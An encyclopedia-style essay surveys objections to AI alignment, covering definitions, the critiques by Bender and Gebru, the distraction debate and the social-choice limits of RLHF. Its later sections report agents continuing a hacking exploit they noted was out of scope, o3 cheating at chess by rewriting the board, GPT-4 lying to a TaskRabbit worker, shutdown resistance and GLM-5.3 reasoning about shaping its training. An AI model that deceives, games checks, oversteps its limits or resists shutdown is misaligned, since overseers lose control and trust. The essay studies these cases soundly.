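# Objections to the Concept of AI Alignment

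## What "AI alignment" means and what it assumes

AI alignment is the project of making an AI system's behaviour or aims match a chosen human target, such as instructions, intentions or values. People who work on it often explain why it is needed by citing cases where a system did what its makers told it to do but not what they meant. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The program steered the boat in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. It worked as instructed, but the score was a poor stand-in for the racing its makers wanted.

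Many researchers think today's alignment methods work badly, but critics who reject the concept itself go further. Some deny that a program has aims to correct. Others argue that human values are too varied to serve as a target, that safety is a matter of ordinary design, or that no one can ever guarantee that a system will match human values.

### How the word came into use

The concern behind AI alignment is older than the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener saw speed as the main problem, because a machine can act before people have the information they need to step in. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine needs to be certain that "the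 purpose put into the machine" is the one they want, and not just a "colorful imitation of it".

Half a century later the concern had moved to machines far more intelligent than people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, traces its prominence to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the same year Soares and Fallenstein, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, gave an early definition of "aligned". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called on the website Edge for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". These are demanding standards,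 since the goals have to be good and someone has to be able to show that the system has them.

Later definitions of alignment were less demanding. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defined the problem in terms of a user's intentions, without addressing whether those intentions are good. Developers then built large language models, which are trained to predict how text continues. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate "apple" into French if a user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the last name blank, but it did not reliably follow plain instructions. According to the 2026 essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, alignment techniques turned this awkward text predictor into a product that anyone could use, and AI researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

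The best-known of these techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

So "alignment", a word for preventing a superhuman machine from turning on its makers, came to mean refining chatbots. The essay's companion piece, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, illustrates the shift with a researcher who said in conversation that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Its author, who had joined the UK government's AI safety institute as a founding research director, thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

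### What a system could align with

An alignment target is whatever a system ought to match, and the proposed targets differ more than the slogans suggest. Gabriel lists six, or five if one combines the preferences people reveal by their behaviour with those they would have if rational and well informed. Suppose a traveller in Paris asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday.

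| Alignment target | What the system goes by | What the traveller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | The lowest fare on the list, with three changes and a night in an airport |
| Intentions | What the user means | The cheapest flight at a tolerable hour |
| Preferences | What the user's behaviour shows, or what the user would want if rational and informed | A dearer direct flight, because the traveller has paid extra for one on every earlier trip |
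| Interests | What is objectively good for the user | Advice to stay at home, because the traveller is deep in debt |
| Values | What is morally right, as the individual or society defines it | A train ticket, if the moral standard in force condemns short flights |

Gabriel moves down this list because he finds a problem at each step. Literal obedience produces the boat going in circles. Intentions can be ill-informed or malicious, and a fast system will face choices about which its user has formed no intention. Behaviour is weak evidence of what people want, since many sets of goals would explain the same choices. People also choose things that harm them, or ask for little because they have never had much. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning is only a partial solution, because a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt somebody. Aligning AI with people's interests deals better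 with self-harm, but stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore ends with values. He adds that, because people disagree about moral principles, the task is to find a fair way of choosing them, not to discover the true moral theory and install it.

In practice, alignment efforts have stopped higher up the table, at human preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that existing efforts, including those on language models, rely heavily on these preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. RLHF fits that description, though its raters express their preferences by comparing answers and may not be the people who will use the model.

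Researchers often reduce the list to two, intent alignment and value alignment. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Paul Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what its users or operators want. An assistant that misreads a calendar and books the wrong Friday is incompetent but still intent aligned. Value alignment is the broader aim that a system act in accordance with human values. An assistant that drafts convincing fake invoices for a fraudster is well aligned with its user's intent but, by most people's standards, badly aligned with human values.

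How much this matters depends on how much authority the system has. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that a translation app doesn't need to share its user's outlook on life. But when an AI acts unprompted on someone's behalf, small differences in values could lead it to do things that the person dislikes and can't undo. Even the narrow term, intent alignment, has more than one definition. The essay defines it as the AI behaving as intended, while Christiano's definition concerns what the AI is trying to do.

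### Three assumptions

All of these definitions assume that a machine's aims or behaviour can count as its own, that there is a target for them to match, and that people can make them match it and check that they do. Critics dispute each of these assumptions.

Definitions of alignment differ in how far they assume that an AI system is an agent with aims. Gabriel treats AI as the design of artificial agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Christiano's definition depends most on this assumption, since only something with aims can try to do anything. A definition based on conduct depends on it less, because one can ask whether a lift or a spreadsheet behaves as intended without supposing that it wants anything. Some people who use the vocabulary of agents are wary of it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment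 Problem*, borrows from economics the model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, but insists that an artificial agent has no inherent values and that its "values" are the mathematical objective people program into it. That describes a language model poorly. Developers reward some outputs, penalise others and see what results, a process that *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* compares to training a dog with treats. A model's tendencies may be "its own" at least in the thin sense that no person wrote them down, though this doesn't settle whether they amount to aims.

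LaCroix observes that the usual definition of alignment leaves open what or whose values count, and the developer, the user, the regulator and the person affected by a decision may all want different things. Gabriel questions the hopeful view that engineers can find a general method of alignment now and let society add its chosen values later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward over time. That suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, which tell people to maximise the good, but it is much less clear how it could accommodate theories built on rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. If he is right, the choice of method already narrows the range of values society can choose from later.

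As for the match, Soares and Fallenstein require a formal understanding of why anyone should be confident in a system, not just a system that seems to meet the challenge. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this difficulty the assurance problem and suggests that it may be much harder than alignment itself. The essay argues that a company that describes its model as aligned is reporting its own impression, without convincing proof. However, the assumption that one can be confident in the match varies widely in strength. Russell's "provably" requires something close to a guarantee, while a chatbot developer may need only that the model behaves well nearly always and that someone notices when it does not. An argument that a guarantee is impossible may therefore not affect the developer's weaker assumption.

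### Is the word too vague?

Some researchers complain that "alignment" has lost any specific meaning because it covers so many targets and so many degrees of match. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) takes its key phrase from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a term with no fixed meaning that rallies people who want different things, and this vagueness benefits whoever ends up defining it. One footnote in the paper cites writers who want AI aligned with standards, wants, motives, communication norms, intents, expectations, goals, values or three kinds of preferences.

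Developers have to resolve this vagueness when they train a model, because somebody must decide which behaviours matter, define them and hire people to judge them. Kirk and colleagues argue that choosing values at this point also means choosing whose values to use. In the datasets they surveyed, several teams asked raters which summary of a text was best, but gave them detailed guidance on what makes a summary good. A Google team had its raters apply a definition of safety derived from the company's AI principles. Other projects let raters use their own definitions and treated disagreement between them as a finding, whereas the Google approach would treat it as error. Kirk and colleagues do not want researchers to give up on alignment, but they do want the makers of a dataset to state beforehand which of these approaches they are taking.

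People who fear a catastrophe from AI also object to the word "alignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that every one of its ambiguities makes the situation look better than it is. "Our model is aligned" can be taken to mean "we have checked that our model is aligned". Success with a tool that waits for commands can be mistaken for success with an agent that acts on its own, or for evidence that present methods will work on superhuman systems. "Solving alignment" can be mistaken for preventing disaster, although a perfectly aligned AI might serve a company that cares about profit and not about people. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans need to keep control over what AIs do, and that matching AIs to human values is relatively unimportant. The post also rejects the idea that there is one problem to solve.

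These complaints are less alike than they appear. Kirk and colleagues argue that the vague word hides who is deciding, while the essay argues that it hides how little anyone has demonstrated. Both seem right about how people use the word. But neither complaint shows that the idea is incoherent, and a developer can answer most of both by stating the target, who chose it, and the evidence that the system matches it.

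Calling a system misaligned because things went badly is a vaguer habit that does more damage. The computer scientist Großmann (2026) gives an example against it in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, it would have seemed to be doing its job, judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time. But if Transformers eventually contribute to some severe social harm, and "misaligned" means "had bad consequences", the system of 2000 becomes misaligned decades later, although nothing about it has changed. The verdict would also depend on when one asks, because the definition doesn't specify how long to wait before counting the harm.

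Großmann compares this to hindsight in the law. A court judging negligence asks what a person could have known at the time and does not infer carelessness from the accident alone. Without a similar rule, misalignment becomes a name for any failure, and no evidence could count against a claim of misalignment. A system can be aligned and still cause harm by bad luck, or be misaligned and cause none. Appealing to intentions helps only if someone specifies them beforehand, because almost any harm can be called unintended afterward.

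The test works better on another case that Großmann reports, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed it as a misalignment incident. One of the AI agents had written "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but the agents continued. The limit existed before the attack and the agents' output referred to it, so one can call their behaviour misaligned without knowing how much harm it did.

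Judging alignment against a target fixed in advance makes the term usable, but only if such a target exists, and Großmann does not believe that human values supply one. He is among the more moderate critics, since he accepts that narrow, well-specified alignment problems have solutions and regards alignment as an important form of risk control. LaCroix also keeps the term, but treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which institutions keep negotiating whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell doubts that a superhuman intelligence would lack goals until people inserted them. She thinks it more likely that goals would have to develop along with the intelligence, as they do in humans.

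Others are more hostile. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender study AI ethics, including the technology's present social harms and who makes it. They object that talk of alignment treats programs as agents and distracts from the companies behind them. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, sees safety as an engineering design task like any other. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that alignment cannot be achieved.

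The critics do not share a single position. LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other on whether people can make very capable AI safe. Mitchell describes something of an AI culture war between people who work on present harms and people who fear superhuman machines, and there are critics of alignment on both sides. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can avert the danger from superhuman machines, while Gebru and Bender see that danger as part of a distraction from present harms.

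## The objection that alignment treats programs as agents and distracts from their makers

AI ethics scholars such as Bender and Gebru object to talk of alignment because of how it affects the people who hear it. They argue that describing a program in mental terms makes it look like an agent, so people blame the program when something goes wrong instead of those who built and sold it. They add that attention and money meanwhile go to imagined future machines, for which nobody is yet accountable. One can accept the claims about agency and blame but doubt the claim about attention and money.

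### How mental words hide people

The oldest part of the argument comes from within computer science. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticized researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Researchers who use them assume what they have yet to show, and may mislead themselves more than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

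In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) extend his complaint to anthropomorphism in general, or describing machines in terms that belong to human minds. They object to "reasoning" and "hallucinating", and also to words for mental failure, since only something able to pay attention can "ignore" an instruction. Even a sentence without mental terms, such as "The model creates realistic video", can mislead by making the model the actor and leaving out the people who built it and use it.

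In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains why people so easily mistake programs for agents. To understand language, a listener works out what a speaker with certain knowledge and beliefs must have been trying to convey, which requires imagining a mind behind the text. People do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the text. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" He expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it.

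Bender's best example of how treating a program as an agent shifts blame away from people is Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot for government services, would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. Rama said the aim was to avoid corruption. Bender answers that awarding contracts almost certainly takes judgement, and that if it does, the politicians elected to exercise that judgement are shirking and have at best replaced it with a lottery.

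Diella shows that officials can use a machine to avoid blame, but mental language is only one of the things that let them do it. Bender cites four reasons, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, why responsibility for software is hard to trace: many people work on it, licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. Only the last has much to do with treating the computer as an agent. A disclaimer can protect a company from blame even when its product is a spreadsheet. Bender also describes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person gets the blame, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car being tested. Better language would remove only one of several obstacles to accountability.

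Calling something an agent does not excuse its owner. If a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay even if the dog wanted to bite. People may well conclude that a program's makers are not responsible because the program has aims, but nothing in the idea of alignment requires that conclusion. An article on AIhub describes a harder problem, which would remain even if nobody used the word "agent". The usual way of finding fault is to identify an actor, a duty and a breach that led to an injury, but what an AI agent does depends on training data, design choices and live inputs in ways that no single person fully controls.

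### Rewriting "the model is misaligned"

Bender and Inie recommend describing systems by what people use them to do, often specifying the input and output. They suggest discussing what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at". Suppose an airline's chatbot keeps producing promises of refunds that the airline doesn't offer. Instead of "The model is misaligned", someone following this advice might write: "The airline uses a text generator to answer customers' questions about refunds. Its supplier tuned it to produce replies that raters liked, and the output includes promises that the airline will not keep."

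The rewrite is a clear improvement for anyone who wants something done about the problem. It names two companies, a task, a likely cause and a standard that the system fails to meet, so a regulator would know whom to contact. It also specifies what the system was supposed to match, which "misaligned" leaves open.

A description in Bender and Inie's terms is less general. If a model praises hopeless business plans and also accepts incorrect sums, calling it "misaligned" suggests that these faults have a common source, in this case training for approval, and that similar faults will appear in untried uses. With some effort, one can also make this point in Bender and Inie's terms by saying that the supplier's tuning produces agreeable output whether or not it is true.

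The rewording works less well for a system that carries out a long task by itself. "What was the company using it to do?" can be answered for the task as a whole, but not for a step that nobody requested and the instructions ruled out. "The company ran software that did this" is accurate, and places responsibility on the company, as Bender and Inie want. But an engineer who has to prevent a recurrence also needs to know what the software would have done if that step had been blocked. A description in terms of goals answers that in a few words, provided that it is true.

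### Does alignment presuppose AGI?

Some critics think that alignment also tacitly assumes a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. In one, the "illusion of consensus", researchers who share the term assume that they share a goal, although their definitions conflict. In another, "generality debt", developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work grows. They criticize AGI as a research goal, not alignment, but generality debt is a problem for alignment as well, because it is hard to say what a system should be aligned with before anyone has decided what it is for.

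In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they debate how to align it with human values, "given that it is coming", and stop asking what kinds of AI systems they want and who should develop them under what constraints.

This account of the word's meaning is out of date. "Alignment" now also covers ordinary chatbots and agents, and the airline can ask whether its chatbot is aligned without believing that AGI will exist. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI risk treating their target as more uniform than it is, and the warning applies to critics of alignment too. But Müller and Spielkamp are right about the order of the questions, and their point also holds for present products. A toy company could align a talking bear perfectly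 with its instructions before anyone had asked whether small children should have one.

### The charge of distraction

The charge that talk of future machines distracts from present harms became prominent in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The research it cited included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Bender, Gebru and others. The paper's listed authors rejected the letter and, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, issued a formal response on 31 March.

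DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute that Gebru founded, combines the complaints about language and priorities. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), it argues that anthropomorphism misattributes agency and that accountability lies with the builders. It says the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and that regulators should work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, calling ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

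The critics also distrusted the motives of the people giving the warnings. PC Gamer noted that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had signed the letter, and that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports Gebru's view that the extinction narrative is a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

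Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the ideas behind this suspicion in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these overlapping movements hope to improve on human beings, expect superhuman machines or give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace them to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

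Bender's 2026 article repeats this account of the ideology, including the charge that its followers treat present suffering as unimportant compared with a future population of simulated people.

The history can't show whether AGI would be dangerous, though it may explain why some people want it. In the same paper, Gebru and Torres make a separate, more useful argument that engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

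This advice is good but limited. The boat-racing program had a very well-defined task, and it still pursued the wrong thing by circling for points. Defining the task didn't prevent the failure, but it made the failure easy to see, because everybody knows what a boat race looks like. No one can list in advance what success would look like in every use of a general chatbot. The proposal therefore makes alignment easier to check, but alignment is still necessary, and the proposal does little for people who must deal with the general systems that companies already sell.

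In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives. Yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about a great deal but would seem similar to a medieval peasant because both want citizens to elect their leaders. The mistake is to treat anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

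Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will put it first, and people who don't will worry more about something like climate change. Müller and Spielkamp disagree, arguing that if one multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually endless line of future generations, no present harm can ever compete, so the priorities are fixed before anyone looks at the facts. Brennan answers that hardly anyone behaves this way. People who rearrange their lives around AI risk mostly think the danger is near and fairly likely, and large funders in the movement also pay for work that helps people now. That seems a fair defence of the people, though not of the calculation, and it doesn't address the accusation that companies use talk of safety to avoid answering for their products.

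### Does the distraction happen?

The charge is easiest to test as a claim about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI, with questions across the three experiments covering whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

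The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that warnings of extinction crowd out other worries. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective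 theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective.

However, Hoes and Gilardi's respondents saw only five headlines, not years of news coverage, and survey respondents don't write laws or award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

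Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Their source is a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong. They don't establish where the money would otherwise have gone, so the figure shows interest in alignment but not that work on present harms lost funding. The sum is also small compared with the money for building AI. Bender cites an estimate of $252.3 billion for global investment in AI in 2024 alone, about 750 times as much.

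Their evidence about influence is stronger. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of real access, but showing distraction would also require evidence that Heinrich or his colleagues dropped work on present harms as a result.

Events have given mixed support to the suspicion that warnings of extinction shelter AI companies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and chief executives of AI companies signed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. But in November 2026 the same center organised a statement calling Anthropic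 "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People who fear extinction can evidently hold a named company to account, though here they did so over a future danger and not over the labour practices and biased systems that concern Gebru and Bender.

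### Can a program have a goal?

Bender's 2026 article argues that today's chatbots, like ELIZA, only manipulate linguistic form, and that their users imagine "a mind that isn't there". She may be right about the mind, but "goal" also has a functional meaning that requires no inner life. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that, when its opponent closes one route, it finds another. Knowing this helps us predict its moves, and we don't have to suppose that it wants to win. McDermott could have accepted this use of the word, since he thought a researcher who named a loop "UNDERSTAND" was begging the question only "until proven innocent".

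People see proof of agency too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it.

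Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and overblown interpretation. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In other experiments, researchers instruct a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver in the same way, and no one would be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose willingness to betray a friend on stage is little evidence of what they would do at home.

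Their warning is about method. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, take the risk seriously and think a functional reading of mental terms may be reasonable. They also accept some of the results, including that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

More recent evidence answers some of their objections. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published in October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that this language model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on LessWrong, also describes models that sometimes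 consider their effect on later versions when they act. Some of these models call the later versions future versions of themselves. Agents have also exceeded their instructions in real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

No one prompted GLM-5.3 to consider its successors, so it is harder to object, as one can with the shutdown experiments, that the researchers got the behaviour they asked for. Other doubts remain. "Occasionally" needs a rate and something to compare it with, which Terrace supplied for Nim. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and a model trained on human writing about AI could be imitating a familiar character. OpenAI reports a related difficulty with one of its experimental models. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about how it might be graded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether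 it "thinks" it is in a test.

For alignment, the wording of that reasoning matters less than whether the reasoning affects what the model does. If GLM-5.3 has, in the functional sense, the goal of shaping its successors, its behaviour should change when it has good evidence that it cannot affect later training. If its behaviour stays the same, the talk of successors is probably just text that doesn't guide what the model does, and "G0034" would be a better name for whatever produced it.

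## The objection that human values give no single target

Even if a program has goals in the functional sense, its makers have to decide what those goals should match. Großmann's view that human values can't settle this rests on three separate doubts: people's values conflict, one person's values may not form a consistent ranking, and values change, partly under the influence of AI.

### A vote that goes in a circle

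Suppose a company asks three users how its chatbot should handle questions about medicine doses. Under policy X, the chatbot answers in full; under Y, it gives a cautious partial answer; and under Z, it refers the user to a pharmacist.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three users disagree about how a company's chatbot should handle medical questions. Ana wants as much information as possible, so she ranks a full answer first, a partial answer second, and no answer last. Ben wants caution, and he ranks a partial answer first, no answer second, and a full answer last. Chloe would rather the chatbot left medicine alone, but she thinks a partial answer is the most dangerous kind, so she ranks no answer first, a full answer second, and a partial answer last. Each ranking is consistent,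 yet whichever policy the company picks, two of the three users would swap it for another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the problem.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. His theorem applies when two or more voters, in any finite number, rank at least three options. No rule for turning their rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

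- It gives a complete ranking, without cycles, for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
- There is no single voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions and fails the first.

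There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. Majority voting would not produce a cycle here if all three users placed the policies on the same scale of caution and preferred whichever was closest to their favourite point. The cycle arises because Chloe ranks the middle option last. The company could also skip the vote and give each user the policy they like best. That works well for the tone of a chatbot's replies, but badly for a request to draft fake invoices, because the person with the most at stake isn't the user.

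Voters in Arrow's theorem also report only the order of their preferences, not the strength. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets the theorem aside partly for this reason, since AI systems may be able to compare the preferences of different people. If Chloe is terrified of overdoses and Ana is only mildly annoyed by referrals, Z looks like the better policy. But deciding how much of Ana's annoyance equals Chloe's fear is also a value judgement.

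### Conflicts within one set of values

Großmann cites Eckersley for the claim that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Eckersley's case rests mainly on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. He uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which produces a circular ranking of populations. The ranking starts with a population so happy that it is better than any number of lives barely worth living.

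1. Make these people happier still, and add a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. That seems no worse, since the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Level everyone's welfare at a point just above the newcomers'. If there are enough newcomers, the equal population seems at least as good.
3. Raise everyone's welfare slightly, which is an improvement.

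The result is a huge population of lives barely worth living that is better than the starting population, which contradicts the assumption that no such population could be better. Each step relies on a principle that many people accept, and one person can accept them all. Eckersley thinks that such conflicts already matter for software that helps hospitals allocate doctors' time, because the software trades off the length and quality of different people's lives.

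He proposes building systems that are uncertain about their objectives. One version lets a system treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two steps of the circle must then remain undecided, because if only one did, the others would combine to decide it. Another version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking must break at least one step of the circle, so in a circle of *n* steps, at least one must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. In the chatbot vote, for example, if the company draws one user's ranking at random, it has a one in three chance of going against each majority, and no other method can bring all three chances below that.

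A system of this kind could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley admits that none of the ways of handling undecided cases is ideal. The person may have no better answer than the system, but someone can be held responsible for the choice. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones mostly will not. His argument therefore counts against giving a system one complete ranking of outcomes, but it is compatible with alignment to a target that is openly incomplete.

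### What RLHF does with the cycle

Current training methods mostly do assume a complete ranking. In RLHF, developers usually fit raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score, *r*, and predicts how often people will prefer one option to another:

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

Here exp(r) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *r*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of about 0.69 gives 67%, matching a vote of 2 to 1. To match all three votes, X would have to score 0.69 more than Y, Y 0.69 more than Z, and Z 0.69 more than X. This is impossible, because X would then have to score over two points more than itself.

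The best-fitting scores make each policy's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each policy is compared three times with each rival and wins three of these six comparisons. Only equal scores predict this, so the reward model gives X, Y and Z the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating each rival. The same predictions would fit users who chose at random. RLHF also discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting point, so if the scores give no reason to change, it keeps behaving as it did before RLHF.

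*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can represent people's preferences only if there are no Condorcet cycles. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of possible responses grows. But a cycle somewhere among thousands of possible responses does little harm if people broadly agree on the best few.

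RLHF can go wrong even when raters agree. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the usual method of fitting these models, Bradley-Terry, can rank answer A below answer B even though every rater prefers A. The method can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair of answers. The first failure disappears if the scores can take any values, because Bradley-Terry then gives the same order as the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a rater ranks it above another.

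These are faults in a method, and researchers are repairing them. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the requirements less often and can handle cycles. Better rules will stop developers from overriding existing agreement, but they can't make Ana, Ben and Chloe agree.

### Preferences in place of values

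A deeper objection is that the raters' choices are not values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not name a particular group whose values should count.

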